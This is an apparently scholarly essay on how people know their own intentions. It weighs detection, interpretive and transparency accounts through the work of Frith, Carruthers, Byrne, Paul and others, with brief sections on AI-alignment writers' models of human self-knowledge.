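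Frith's early account does concern how people identify their intentions, because the monitor is supposed to make them aware of what they intend before they respond. The comparator, by contrast, identifies movements. It takes the goal as given and checks whether the commands, or the movement that follows, will match it. This process does not require determining whether the goal belongs to an intention rather than a wish, and the check does not produce a belief of the form "I intend to open the door". A match might give the woman evidence that the movement was hers, but only at about the time she moved, and she had already decided at lunch to answer the door. Likewise, Daniel has sent no commands to his legs when he says at eleven that he is going running.

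The model is also harder to apply to thought insertion. Frith acknowledged in 2012 that applying it depends on whether thinking is a kind of action. Carruthers believes that it often is, because much conscious thought takes place in inner speech, and producing speech is an action even when it is silent. If so, a faulty prediction could make a person's inner speech seem to come from someone else. But when the sentence "I'll run tomorrow" goes through Daniel's head, even a working comparator could indicate only that he produced it, not whether he was making a resolution or daydreaming.

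Roche allows that the comparator model may be wrong about passivity experiences, but his argument only requires it to be a serious alternative. If faulty predictions can explain why a patient feels like a puppet, her delusion is no longer clear evidence that a monitor for intentions exists and has broken.

### The argument from double dissociation

Schizophrenia is only part of Nichols and Stich's case. They argue that people detect their own mental states with one mechanism and other people's with another. If so, each should be able to fail while the other still works, a pattern psychologists call a double dissociation. By 1994 Frith had come to think that a single fault impaired both abilities, and that patients with passivity experiences had lost the capacity to represent anyone's mental states, including their own. Nichols and Stich reply that Frith's own later studies count against this.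 In 1996 Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these symptoms could answer questions about other people's minds quite well.

They turn to autism for the opposite pattern. Autistic children often fail tests of whether they understand false beliefs. In one test, a child sees that a candy box contains pencils and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. Yet many autistic people can describe their own thoughts. Russell Hurlburt and colleagues gave beepers to three adults with Asperger syndrome and asked them to write down what was in their minds whenever the beeper sounded. One of them, Robert, reported trying to work out how to get to an appointment, which took the form of an image of himself walking near Euston station in London. The volunteers found the task easier than the researchers had expected. Hurlburt had also tried the method with people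 with schizophrenia, and one patient could do it only until his symptoms returned.

Nichols also cites a study by Farrant and colleagues of how children remember lists of numbers. The researchers expected autistic children to do badly when asked how they remembered the numbers, but found no significant difference between them and the other children. One autistic child explained that he had remembered a six and an eight as 68.

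Carruthers replies that children often remember numbers by picturing them or repeating them silently. He accepts that people have fairly direct access to images and inner speech, and thinks they can report these as easily as they report numbers written on paper. So the study does not show that autistic children can detect their beliefs or intentions. Similarly, Robert may have had direct access to an image of himself near the station, but he also knew he was planning a route rather than remembering a walk. The study does not show how he knew this. He might have detected it or inferred it from having an appointment.

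The three adults were also not clear examples of people who cannot understand other minds, since all of them could pass simple tests of this ability. Peter, who had made the least progress in understanding other minds, was the one who could not do the beeper task. Nichols and Stich point out that he could still discuss his current experience in interviews. They suggest that people who take little interest in mental states may not mention their own, much as someone who knows nothing about birds may not mention a rare one in a forest. This is a fair reply, but three volunteers are too few to settle the matter.

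The evidence from schizophrenia is weak too. Roche cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Sprong and colleagues, which found that people with schizophrenia are considerably worse than others at understanding other minds. The analysis covered patients of all kinds, so it does not show that those with passivity experiences share the problem. But the studies that seemed to show these patients do not share it were tiny. One included seven of them and another included one.

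### Would anyone notice a broken detector?

Roche raises a more general objection that applies to arguments on both sides. He asks what life would be like for someone whose detector had stopped working but who could still understand other people. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, holds that people always learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. Most defenders of a detector accept that people sometimes do this, because people confabulate, sincerely giving false accounts of their own states or reasons. Someone without a working detector could therefore still use interpretation to learn about their own attitudes.

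Suppose Daniel's detector has failed, and at midnight his sister asks what he is doing in the morning. He remembers setting his alarm and turning down breakfast, and says he is going running. He is probably right. If he is wrong, his sister is unlikely to challenge him, because people usually accept what others say about their own minds. His answer might also lead him to form the intention, which would make it look as if he had been right. He may not notice anything odd, just as split-brain patients confabulate without realising it, even when an experimenter has just reminded them why they might.

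Interpretation could produce an answer even if Daniel had done nothing relevant. Roche imagines a woman who is sitting quietly when someone asks what she is thinking about. She has an important presentation the next day, so she says she was thinking about that. Answers like hers would often be false, but nobody could easily tell.

If Roche is right, Engelbert and Carruthers cannot conclude much from the apparent absence of people who are unable to report one type of mental state. Such people might go unnoticed because they can answer questions about their desires or intentions by interpretation. Roche's view would also weaken Nichols and Stich's argument. A patient with a broken monitor and an intact understanding of minds should sound ordinary and should not say that cosmic strings are moving her arm, so a broken monitor would not be enough to explain that delusion.

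Roche still expects a person with a broken detector to be less accurate than other people. The difference should be clearest when that person has nothing to interpret. An experimenter could ask her to choose silently between two identical buttons and to name her choice before pressing one. If she could learn her choice only by interpreting herself, she would have to guess which button she had chosen. But naming a button might make her press it, so the experimenter would need some record of her choice from before she spoke.

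## The view that the mind interprets itself

On the interpretive view, people learn about their own minds by interpreting evidence about themselves, and have no inner detector that could break. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a view of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that people use the same methods, in principle, to find out about themselves and about others. The amount of evidence may differ, and Ryle thought that in some respects it is easier to find out about somebody else than about oneself.

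An obvious objection to this view is that nobody has to watch her own behaviour to know that she is thinking about the weather. Ryle's reply, as the philosopher Alex Byrne explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, was that people can learn what they are thinking from their inner speech, which he called "silent soliloquy", just as they can learn what a friend is thinking by listening to her.

The psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea in papers of 1967 and 1972. According to his self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, especially when they have few clear inner signs. Someone asked whether he likes brown bread might say he supposes so, since he is always eating it. Bem was mainly concerned with likes, dislikes and opinions, so his theory does not directly show how people know their intentions.

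Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argued in 1993 that people have no direct knowledge of any of their mental states. Much of her evidence came from young children. In the candy-box test, three-year-olds who find pencils in the box often say they had expected pencils all along. Children tend to make this mistake about themselves at the same age as they make it about others, as one would expect if they understood their own minds and other people's through the same developing theory.

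### One faculty for all minds

The most detailed version of the view is Carruthers's Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, which he presents in *The Opacity of Mind*. He thinks Gopnik's claim is too strong because people have direct access to what they see and hear. He also thinks the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner did not go far enough, since they emphasised self-interpretation but still held that people can introspect many of their thoughts.

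On his theory, people use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out both their own thoughts and other people's. The faculty receives information that the brain makes widely available to its systems. This includes sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not judgements, decisions or intentions.

Suppose the bell rings and the woman in the chair forms an intention to go to the door. Her mindreading faculty receives the sound of the bell, an image of the hallway and the words "I'd better get that" in inner speech, but not the intention itself. It infers from these inputs that she intends to go to the door. If a friend beside her had said the same words aloud, the faculty would have reached the same conclusion about the friend. The main difference is that only the woman can hear her own inner speech.

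Carruthers thinks that people can know some of what is in their minds without interpreting it. The woman can know directly that she is picturing a hallway, or that she feels a desire to see her visitor. But he thinks she does have to interpret her intentions. In *The Will*, he describes intentions as "cold" states, meaning that they are not feelings, although they can produce feelings when a person recalls them.

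Carruthers defines an interpretive process as one that uses information about a person's circumstances, her behaviour or the rest of her mental life. Such a process can be fast and reliable. Alex Byrne points out that people could have privileged access to their minds even if they always had to interpret themselves, because evidence about themselves might be much easier to get than evidence about others. But the theory rules out infallible self-knowledge, since the information a person relies on will sometimes be wrong. Carruthers adds that more evidence does not always lead to better conclusions.

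The theory also does not require the faculty to find a property that marks the woman's intention as an intention. The faculty only needs evidence that intentions usually produce and wishes usually do not, and it can also use the context. When a piece of evidence is ambiguous, like Daniel's image of the path by the river, the faculty has to rely on other clues, such as the alarm he has just set.

Carruthers supports the theory partly with an argument about evolution. Early humans lived in complex social groups, where predicting what others would do was a great advantage. They had a less obvious need for a separate system to monitor their own thoughts. He also argues that one faculty is simpler than two. These arguments seem fairly weak by themselves. A creature that makes plans might well benefit from keeping track of them, and simplicity matters only if the simpler theory explains the evidence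 equally well. His case therefore depends mostly on experiments in which people confabulate. He presents it as an inference to the best explanation, which future discoveries could overturn.

### Why it feels direct

On this view, people are always interpreting themselves. Carruthers argues that they do not notice because the process is swift and unconscious. Understanding speech is similar. A listener has to work out what a speaker means, but she usually just seems to hear it. Gopnik compared self-knowledge to expertise in chess. An expert may feel that she sees a checkmate three moves ahead, although long practice has taught her to make the inferences quickly.

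Carruthers also suggests that people naturally assume they know their own minds directly because the assumption simplifies the faculty's work. Split-brain patients confabulate without realising it, so a person can evidently feel that she knows her mind directly when she has only interpreted her own behaviour. People therefore cannot use this feeling to settle the dispute, though it may sometimes be accurate.

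Alex Byrne argues that this part of Carruthers's case mainly explains why people are attracted to the idea that they cannot be wrong about their own thoughts. That is different from the idea that they know their thoughts without interpretation, about which most people may have no opinion.

### Is "I'll do it" a decision?

At eleven o'clock, Daniel says to himself, "I'll run tomorrow". He is certainly conscious of the sentence. If the sentence is his decision, he is conscious of at least one decision, and the interpretive view is false.

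Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic, unconscious thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate, conscious thinking (System 2). A critic could accept all the evidence of confabulation and still argue that people have to interpret only the intentions that come from System 1, and are directly aware of the ones they form by deliberate reasoning. Carruthers gave his answer in 2007. The philosopher Tillmann Vierkant examines it closely in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* (2015). As he and others present it, the argument goes roughly as follows.

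1. A decision settles the question of what to do. Once a person has made it, she does not need to reason further about whether to do the thing.
2. Saying "I'll run tomorrow" does not settle the question by itself. It leads to a run only if Daniel understands the words, takes them to express a commitment of his own, and is disposed to keep to it.
3. This further processing is unconscious.
4. So if anything settles the question, it is something unconscious, and the sentence is not a decision.

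Carruthers suggests that people have a standing desire to do what they have told themselves they will do. When Daniel hears himself say "I'll run tomorrow", he unconsciously comes to believe that he has decided to run. This belief and his desire to keep to his decisions together make him settle on running. The sentence is then one of the causes of his run, much as a reminder from his sister might be. Or he may have decided unconsciously before he spoke, and the sentence expresses that decision.

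The argument applies equally to mental images. If it is sound, the conscious events that people take to be their intentions are at most causes or effects of their actual intentions. Carruthers concludes that there is no such thing as conscious agency. Daniel could still know at eleven that he intends to run, because he could interpret the sentence correctly long before dawn. But the sentence would be evidence of his intention, as it would be for his sister if he said it aloud.

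The philosopher Alfred Mele rejects the argument. He holds that conscious intentions clearly sometimes lead directly to the signals that move the body, and he finds the idea of a standing desire implausible. Vierkant replies that Mele gives no positive reason for the first claim, and that the argument requires only that some unconscious deliberation about whether to act always follows the inner sentence, with or without a standing desire. This does seem to happen sometimes. When a man tells himself "get up now" and then rolls over for another five minutes, the sentence evidently did not settle the matter. But most cases are not like this, and Vierkant does not think the exceptions show that a conscious thought can never settle what a person will do.

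The second step seems to be the weak point, because a state can settle a question and still need further processing to produce an action. Bratman could intend to take a cab at six and still not take one, if he did not notice that it was six or know where to find a cab. Such processing concerns how and when to carry out the intention, and does not reopen the question of whether to act. But Carruthers needs the processing after an inner sentence to be deliberation about *whether* to act, and he has not shown that it always is. As Vierkant notes, even complete knowledge of the brain might not settle this, because people would still have to agree on what counts as deliberation.

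Carruthers's recent work makes the difficulty worse. He now says that a recalled intention can get support from the value a person places on being steadfast, which gives her a desire to carry it out, very like the standing desire in the earlier argument. If an intention can rely on such a desire and still be an intention, an inner sentence can't be ruled out as an intention just because it relies on one. The two may still differ in degree. Carruthers lists other things that sustain an intention, such as its control over attention, and an inner sentence might not have these effects unless the person already had an intention.

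Vierkant suggests that the dispute involves two senses of "settling a question". In one sense, Daniel settles the question if he consciously understands himself as having settled it and would sincerely say so. In the other, he settles it only if he is actually set to act without further deliberation. Philosophers could then describe intentions in either of two ways:

- Daniel has an intention whenever he consciously takes the matter to be settled. He then knows his intention in a special way, but some intentions will have no power to move him.
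- Daniel has an intention only if he is actually set to act. His conscious decision makes this likely, but he could be wrong about it, so he knows of his intention only by observing himself.

Vierkant does not choose between them. The second fits better with the idea that an intention tends to make a person act, which separates it from a wish. It would also give Carruthers much of what he wants, but only if unconscious deliberation does follow inner speech. Other philosophers, including Sarah Paul, argue that people can decide consciously.

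### Patients who disown one hand but not the other

A different challenge comes from neurology. If people learn their intentions by interpreting their behaviour, one might expect patients with an anarchic hand to invent intentions for it. The woman whose left hand put fish bones in her mouth did not. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, compares these patients with people who have utilisation behaviour, who automatically use objects in front of them even when it is inappropriate. One patient walked into a room, saw a bed, undressed and began to get in. Patients with this condition do not find their actions strange, and may explain them by saying "I thought you wanted me to do that".

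An interpretive theorist could say that the mindreading faculty works normally in both groups but receives different evidence. Perhaps an anarchic movement feels unintended in some way, and utilisation behaviour does not. Peters thinks it more likely that the faculty is damaged in people with utilisation behaviour. Some of them have damage to a brain area that seems important for understanding minds, and their explanations hardly mention their own wishes or intentions. The faculty seems intact in people with an anarchic hand, who can tell which of their movements they intend.

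But one patient had both conditions. His anarchic left hand troubled him, but the utilisation behaviour he showed with his right hand did not. Peters argues that the mindreading faculty would have to be both working and damaged in this patient, and concludes that mindreading cannot be the only way people learn their intentions.

The patient is a puzzle for the theory, but he contradicts it only if utilisation behaviour involves a damaged mindreading faculty, and his case is itself a reason to doubt that it does. Without that claim, an interpretive theorist can return to the first explanation, that one working faculty received different evidence about each hand. This explanation is incomplete until someone identifies the evidence. A single patient also can't show which of these theories is true of everyone else.

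Peters also corrects Carruthers's account of one experiment. In 1992 Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to choose which index finger to lift when they heard a click, and used a magnet to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement. People tended to lift the finger on the side opposite the stimulation. Carruthers wrote that the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift that finger. Peters found no such claim in the original paper, which reported only that 80% of participants were unaware of any effect on their responses. Failing to notice an outside influence is different from inventing a decision, so the experiment does not show that anyone confabulated.

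He suggests that the magnet might even have caused a real urge to lift the finger, which people could then have reported correctly. This is possible, but it would not weaken the theory much, because Carruthers already accepts that people can feel their desires directly, and an urge to lift a finger is not yet an intention to lift it.

### Reporting a plan while sitting still

The oldest objection to the interpretive view is that people can say what they plan to do even when they have not done anything they could interpret. A woman sitting motionless can still answer at once when someone asks what she is about to do.

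An interpretive theorist will reply that the woman has plenty of evidence of her intention. She may have heard the bell, pictured the hallway, said something to herself, or remembered agreeing at lunch to answer the door. This reply seems good for many everyday plans. If an unconscious decision regularly causes a sentence in inner speech, the sentence will be good evidence of the decision, and the woman will understand it as quickly as she would understand a friend.

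The reply is weaker if people can make plans without any words or images. Hurlburt, who ran the beeper studies, reported with Akhter in 2008 that some people describe having definite thoughts with no words, images or other symbols. They called this "unsymbolized thinking". Carruthers has to say that people infer that they had these thoughts, perhaps from their circumstances or from images they had a moment before. That is believable if the bell has just rung, since anyone watching the woman could guess what she was thinking, but much less believable if she had silently decided to give her visitor a blue umbrella and nothing she had seen, felt or pictured related to umbrellas.

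If people could reliably report plans like this, that would be strong evidence against the interpretive view. But reports of unsymbolized thoughts do not show that they can. A person may have had a brief image and forgotten it, or may have formed the plan only when the beeper sounded. Even if she later hands over the umbrella, her report might have caused her to do so.

### Byrnes on the brain's model of itself

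Two recent accounts of the human mind come from researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In *The Active Self* and other essays in the same series, Steven Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. Some of what it has to predict is its own activity, so it learns a simplified model of itself. He compares this model to a map, which can be useful even if some things on it do not exist.

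In most people's models, the central figure is what Byrnes calls the Active Self, an entity that seems to be the original source of a person's wants and decisions, with nothing earlier causing them. Byrnes thinks that nothing in the brain corresponds to it. People acquire the idea because the brain resembles other things that they understand as agents. Someone watching a friend drink coffee cannot predict exactly how her arm will move, but can predict that the cup will reach her mouth, and so naturally says that she *wants* the coffee. Similarly, the individual thoughts in a brain's own planning are often surprising but tend to lead to particular results, so the brain's model includes an inner agent that wants those results.

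In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes explains motivation without this agent. Thoughts have valence, which is roughly how motivating or demotivating they are. Some thoughts are also self-reflective, meaning they represent the person as thinking or doing something. An action seems intentional when it follows a motivating self-reflective thought, such as "I'm getting out of bed". The action often comes within a fraction of a second, and people call the thought an intention.

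Byrnes gives the example of a person who wants to get up but finds the pillow too soft. The thought of *myself getting up* is motivating, and so is the feeling of the pillow. She attributes the thought to the Active Self because it is self-reflective, and says "I want to get up". The feeling of the pillow isn't self-reflective, so it seems to be an urge that interferes with what she wants. According to Byrnes, the same brain produces both, and both affect behaviour in the same general way.

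On this account, an intention differs from a mere thought in two ways. It activates the brain's program for an action, such as standing up, and so can lead straight to the movement, unlike the thought of standing up as something that could happen. It must also be motivating enough for the action to follow. A person recognizes an intention because her brain has learned which thoughts usually lead to which actions and interprets what is happening accordingly, not because she looks inward and observes an Active Self. This interpretation can be wrong. A programmer absorbed in his work may type a word without any thought about himself, but later say that he decided to type it, because that is what usually happens.

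Another of Byrnes's examples shows that the model can also leave out something that looks like an intention. A man who is trying to quit smoking takes everything out of his father's bag, finds a cigarette at the bottom and puts everything back. He may say that he did it "unthinkingly", because he never reflected that he was getting a cigarette. Yet he worked out the steps and followed them, which looks very much like intentional action by Bratman's standards. If so, whether a thought is self-reflective helps to explain why people *call* it an intention but does not determine whether it is one.

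Byrnes agrees with Carruthers that people misunderstand the source of their actions. But he gives conscious thoughts a more direct role, since the thought that people call an intention can help cause the action. His account of the sequence applies most easily to immediate actions. Daniel says at eleven that he will run at dawn, so his intention cannot just be a thought a moment before he moves. Byrnes could point instead to a longer pattern, in which Daniel's thoughts of himself running keep motivating him to plan. The whole account relies heavily on introspection and on general ideas about how brains learn, and it would need experiments to show that the brain identifies intentions in this way.

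### Wentworth and Lorell on inferring what one values

John Wentworth and David Lorell observe that people often talk as if they could be wrong about their values, meaning what they ultimately care about. Someone might say that he thought he wanted a thing but found it disappointing when he tried it. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that people have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs as they do others. In their view, people learn about their values largely from reward, by which they mean the brain's signals of enjoyment or aversion.

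They give the example of a man who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. Then he learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again, because he already believes that he values health. Finally he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, so he partly discounts his disgust as evidence about what he values.

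The last step is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but it is weaker evidence once someone learns that a sprinkler was on all night. In the same way, an automatic aversion to insects can explain the man's disgust even if he does not disvalue escamoles.

It is less clear that there are any real values for him to discover. Wentworth and Lorell say only that people reason *as though* there were. Wentworth compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple does not exist outside the video, but a viewer can still learn about it and predict how it will look in the next frame. If half the screen turns blue, she will conclude that the television is faulty, not that half the apple has turned blue.

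A critic can object that if there is no real apple, nothing determines whether the blue patch is a fault or part of the picture. Two people could likewise disagree about whether a pleasure reveals what someone values or only distorts the evidence, and further evidence might not settle it. Wentworth accepts that some uncertainty may remain. He compares it to estimating the temperature of a gas in a simple statistical model, where a little uncertainty remains even if one knows every particle's speed. But this reply seems too optimistic for the cases that matter most. The uncertainty about temperature is tiny, whereas people who know all the same facts about a pleasure may completely disagree about whether it reflects someone's values.

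The account does not directly explain how people recognise intentions, because a person can value something without intending to act on it. The man may conclude that he values escamoles and yet not intend to order them. But people could use the same kind of reasoning to tell an intention from a pleasant thought. Suppose Daniel feels satisfied as he pictures himself running at dawn. He might feel this way because he has planned to run or because he likes to think of himself as a runner. If he gets the same feeling on nights when he has no plans to run, it is poor evidence that he intends to run tomorrow.

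## The view that we know our intentions by deciding

On the transparency view, the woman in the chair can learn what she intends by working out what to do, whereas on the detection and interpretive views she finds out about an intention she already has. If someone asks whether she is going to answer the door, she thinks about the bell and the visitor rather than about herself, and she can answer once she has decided.

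The idea comes from a remark about belief by the philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982. Evans wrote that if someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would attend to the same "outward phenomena" as if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call the question about belief transparent because a person looks through it to a question about the world.

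Alex Byrne's half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011) treats this as an inference from "There will be a war" to "I believe that there will be a war". Anyone who draws the inference believes its premise, so the conclusion is true, even though a coming war is no evidence of what any particular person believes. This holds even for a silly belief. A man who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so can correctly conclude that he expects it. He doesn't have to inspect his state to see whether it is a belief, because he would not normally draw the conclusion from something he was only imagining. For belief, then, the procedure seems to avoid the typing task.

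It is harder to say which question about the world could do the same for "Do I intend to run tomorrow?"

### Moran on making up one's mind

Richard Moran developed Evans's remark in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He thinks that people have a special authority about their beliefs because they are responsible for forming them. They make up their minds by considering reasons, and can then report the result. He extends this to intentions, which people form by considering reasons for acting.

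Vierkant illustrates the idea with a woman addicted to gambling. She may know, as a psychologist might, that she will very probably gamble tonight, but this knowledge doesn't give her an intention to gamble. If she considers what to do and decides against gambling, she intends not to gamble, and she knows it, even if she later gives in. On Moran's view, an intention would seem alien to her if she could discover it only from evidence and had no reason of her own for having it.

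Sarah Paul argues in *The transparency of intention* (2015) that the approach fails for intention. Moran worked it out mainly for belief, which has a single standard, truth. Once a person has concluded that it is raining, she has nothing further to settle about whether to believe it. Actions have no such single standard. A shopper may see no reason to prefer any of twenty identical cans of soup, yet know which one she is going to take. A smoker may conclude that he ought to quit, yet know that he intends to carry on. A runner at a fork in an unfamiliar trail can opt for the right-hand path, and know that she has, without considering any reasons.

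Byrne gives similar examples. Someone making a drink may think it equally good to pour the vodka or the orange juice first, and still know that he intends to start with the vodka. Someone else may see every reason to go to a dinner party but be too listless to go, so he would be wrong to conclude that he intends to.

Moran could answer that "What shall I do?" differs from "What would be best?" A person can answer the first question by picking a can of soup without judging it best. This seems right, but then her choice, rather than her reasons, explains how she knows what she intends. The view also has trouble with plans already made. When Daniel's sister asks him at midnight what he is doing in the morning, she wants to know about a plan he made an hour ago. If he considers again whether to run, he may form a new intention and report that one instead.

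### Byrne's rule

Byrne proposes that the matching question is about the future. His rule lets a person move from "I will go to the dinner party" to "I intend to go to the dinner party".

The forecast does not seem to be inferred from the intention. Byrne points out that people often fail to do what they intend, so an observer who knew only a person's intention to go and his record of following through would be rash to conclude that he will go. Yet a person who has just decided to go says "I'll go" without that caution.

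The rule needs an exception. A student who has skipped the lectures may know that he will fail the exam without intending to fail. A bomber pilot who intends to destroy a factory may be sure that his raid will also kill civilians nearby, which he does not intend. Byrne considers changing the premise to "I will *intentionally* do it", but a person can intend to do something unintentionally. For example, someone who wanted to trip by accident might walk while looking up at the sky.

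He therefore adds the condition that a person will not apply the rule if she thinks her belief about what she will do rests on good evidence. The bell rings most evenings and the woman in the chair always answers it, so she may predict that she will go to the door. Because she bases this prediction on evidence, she does not conclude that she intends to go. Daniel's belief that he will run tomorrow can hardly rest on his poor record of early mornings, so he may conclude that he intends to run.

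Byrne argues that people who respect this condition will mostly reach true conclusions by following the rule. The condition also explains why they cannot know other people's intentions in the same way. If Byrne believes that André is about to step on an ant, he will normally have evidence for it, and André very probably doesn't intend to.

But the rule seems to miss some ordinary cases. A handout from a 2015 MIT seminar on self-knowledge, which sets out Paul's objections, gives the example of a driver who says she intends to get petrol on the way home, although she might forget. People often talk about what they intend precisely when they are not prepared to say they will do it, and in those cases Byrne's rule has no premise to start from. The rule can also produce false conclusions. If an anxious man is convinced, without any evidence, that he is about to trip and fall, following the rule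 would lead him to conclude that he intends to trip and fall.

### The worn-out shoes

The most serious objection to Byrne's rule concerns side effects. Byrne takes an example from Bratman, adapted here to Daniel. Suppose Daniel has entered a marathon on Sunday. He believes that he will run it and that doing so will wear down his shoes. He knows that he intends to run the marathon but does not intend to wear down his shoes.

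Byrne says that the belief about the shoes rests on evidence. Paul asks what the evidence is. It seems to be Daniel's intention to run, together with the fact that running wears down shoes. If so, Daniel has to know that he intends to run, and that he does not intend to damage his shoes, before he can tell where the exception applies. But the rule was supposed to explain how he knows these things.

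Byrne has a partial answer. Daniel's evidence could be the claim "I will run the marathon", which is about Sunday and does not mention an intention. From this claim and what he knows about rubber, he can infer that his shoes will wear down, and the reasoning up to this point is not circular.

But Daniel also needs to know which belief rests on which. Wearing down his running shoes on Sunday would be a good sign that he will run that day, so either belief could support the other. He can't work out which one he started from by thinking about the marathon and the shoes. He knows he started from the belief about running because he decided to run, and this is very close to the knowledge the rule was meant to provide.

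The means to an end raise a similar problem. Suppose Daniel can only reach the start of the race by taking the 6.40 bus, and he concludes that he will take it. His belief about the bus depends on his belief about the race, just as his belief about the shoes does. Yet he *does* intend to take the bus. An exception that excludes the shoes seems to exclude the bus too, unless he can tell that he reached his belief about the bus by planning and his belief about the shoes by prediction.

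Matthew Boyle makes a related objection in a 2024 book, which Byrne discusses in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (2025). Boyle says that a person may think "I will go shopping" either as a decision or as a mere prediction. He argues that the step to "I intend to go shopping" makes sense only if she thinks it as a decision, and concludes that she must already have some implicit awareness of her intention.

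Byrne replies that the shopper has the same belief in both cases, that she will go shopping, but acts on it differently depending on where it came from. If she has decided to go, she will look up the bus to the mall, whereas someone who expects to be marched there at gunpoint probably won't. Byrne grants this difference but denies that it shows any awareness of an intention. The shopper's intention explains why she believes she will go, but Boyle has not shown that she has access to that fact.

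This is a fair reply to Boyle, since a state can guide a person's planning without her knowing what sort of state it is. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the exception, which works only if she can tell whether her belief rests on evidence. Byrne's account may not require her to be aware of the intention itself, but it does require her to know something about how she came to expect the trip.

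Bahjat Fumani (2023), in *Intention, Intentional Action, and Self-Knowledge*, rejects Moran's, Boyle's and Byrne's accounts of intention and starts from practical skill instead. The proposed rule is that if someone knows how to do something, and knows through that ability that she is doing it, she can ascribe the intention to herself through the same ability. This avoids the problem about shoes, because nobody wears down shoes by exercising a skill at wearing them down. As stated, though, the rule begins with an action in progress, so it fits the woman already crossing the hall better than it fits Daniel in bed at eleven.

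### Paul's account

Paul keeps Moran's idea that people can know their intentions by making up their minds, but drops the idea that they do so by considering the world. Her account depends on the difference between a decision, which is a conscious event at a particular moment, and an intention, which is a state that may last for months.

At eleven, Daniel consciously decides to run. He understands, at least implicitly, that people generally intend to do what they have decided to do, so he believes that he intends to run. At midnight he can rely on his memory of the decision. Paul thinks Daniel can still know what he intends after forgetting the decision, just as people know many facts without remembering how they learned them.

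This makes her an ally of Ryle, and she describes her view as a version of his. Daniel applies a theory of how minds work to himself, as he might to his sister. But he has different evidence in his own case, because normally only he is aware of his silent decision. The intention also needn't seem alien to him, because he played a part in forming it rather than just discovering it.

Inferring an intention from a decision gives knowledge only if the inference is fairly reliable. Paul argues that it is more reliable than inferring a belief from a conscious judgement. An employer might sincerely judge that women and men are equally talented musicians and still keep favouring men. His conduct is a reason to doubt that he ever believed they were equally talented. When someone decides to do something and then does not do it, the usual explanation is that she changed her mind, which people can often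 reasonably do without new evidence. In that case she did have the intention, though not for long.

This explanation has some merit, but it may be too easy to give, since almost any failure to act can be described as a change of mind. If Daniel decides every night to get up and run, but does so only once a month, we could say that he forms thirty intentions and abandons twenty-nine, or that most of his decisions never produced an intention. Paul needs a change of mind to be the right explanation most of the time, and the way we ordinarily describe these failures doesn't show that it is.

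Daniel must also know that he has made a decision. The thought "I'll run tomorrow" might be a decision, a guess or a line from a daydream, so he still seems to face the typing task. Paul answers that deciding is something like promising. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it, rather than describing one she made earlier. Similarly, Daniel commits himself to running by telling himself that he will run and taking this to settle the matter.

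Antonia Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, gives a more ambitious answer. She calls the typing task the "attitude problem" and argues that several influential accounts of self-knowledge fail to solve it for belief. Her example is a parent who suddenly thinks that her son will never be good at maths, then wonders whether she believes it or was just entertaining the possibility. Peacocke proposes that people can control which attitude they take up in conscious thought. If they take it up intentionally, they know which it is, as they know other things they do intentionally.

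On her view, a decision to run and the self-ascription of an intention to run can be one act under two descriptions. Daniel then doesn't need to infer his intention from his decision. This removes the step that Paul has to defend, but it assumes that people know what they are doing when they act intentionally, and that kind of knowledge is part of what needed explaining.

### Paul's reply to Carruthers

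Paul's account would fail if there were no conscious decisions. Carruthers argues that there are none, because an inner sentence never settles what a person will do. Paul argues that inner speech and mental images can themselves be decisions, even if they are all that people are aware of when they introspect.

Paul holds that the act of expressing the commitment is the decision, just as there is no promise apart from the act of promising. Paul therefore rejects Carruthers's assumption that a separate, unconscious decision has to come before or after Daniel's inner sentence.

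This is more than talk because the act brings with it the demands that Bratman described. Daniel is now open to criticism if he makes plans that conflict with the run or drops it for no reason. Paul also thinks it plausible that people are generally disposed to try to do what they decide to do. Carruthers used a disposition like this to argue that the inner sentence could not be the decision, but Paul treats it as part of the normal background against which a sentence can be a decision.

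Her reply succeeds against the claim that an event cannot be a decision if it depends on unconscious processes to have its effects. A promise, too, leads to action only if the speaker remembers it and cares about keeping it. But she concedes part of Carruthers's view by accepting that a decision can fail to produce an intention. Daniel's conscious decision is therefore strong but fallible evidence of the state that will get him out of bed, and Carruthers would say almost the same about the inner sentence. They disagree much less about how Daniel knows what he intends than about whether he consciously decides.

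### Missing, lapsed and failed intentions

People seem to form many intentions without deciding anything. A woman who has worked in the same office for years intends to go in tomorrow, but may not have thought about it. If she follows Moran and asks herself what to do, she will get the right answer, though perhaps only by making a decision she hadn't made before. She can begin to apply Byrne's rule, since she would certainly say "I'll be at work". But she also has excellent evidence for this, and if she thinks her belief rests on that evidence, she can't use the rule to conclude that she intends to go. Paul's account covers this case best because it allows people to rely on their habits and standing policies as well as their decisions. However, the woman's colleagues know her habits too, so her access to her intention is less special here.

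A lapsed intention is more troublesome for Paul. Suppose Daniel decided in March to learn Portuguese, then gradually stopped planning around it without ever deciding to give up. When someone asks him in June whether he intends to learn Portuguese, he remembers the decision and wrongly says yes. On Byrne's rule, his answer depends on whether he still believes that he will learn Portuguese. If that belief faded along with the intention, he can't say "I will" and will answer correctly, but if he still holds it out of habit, he will make the same mistake.

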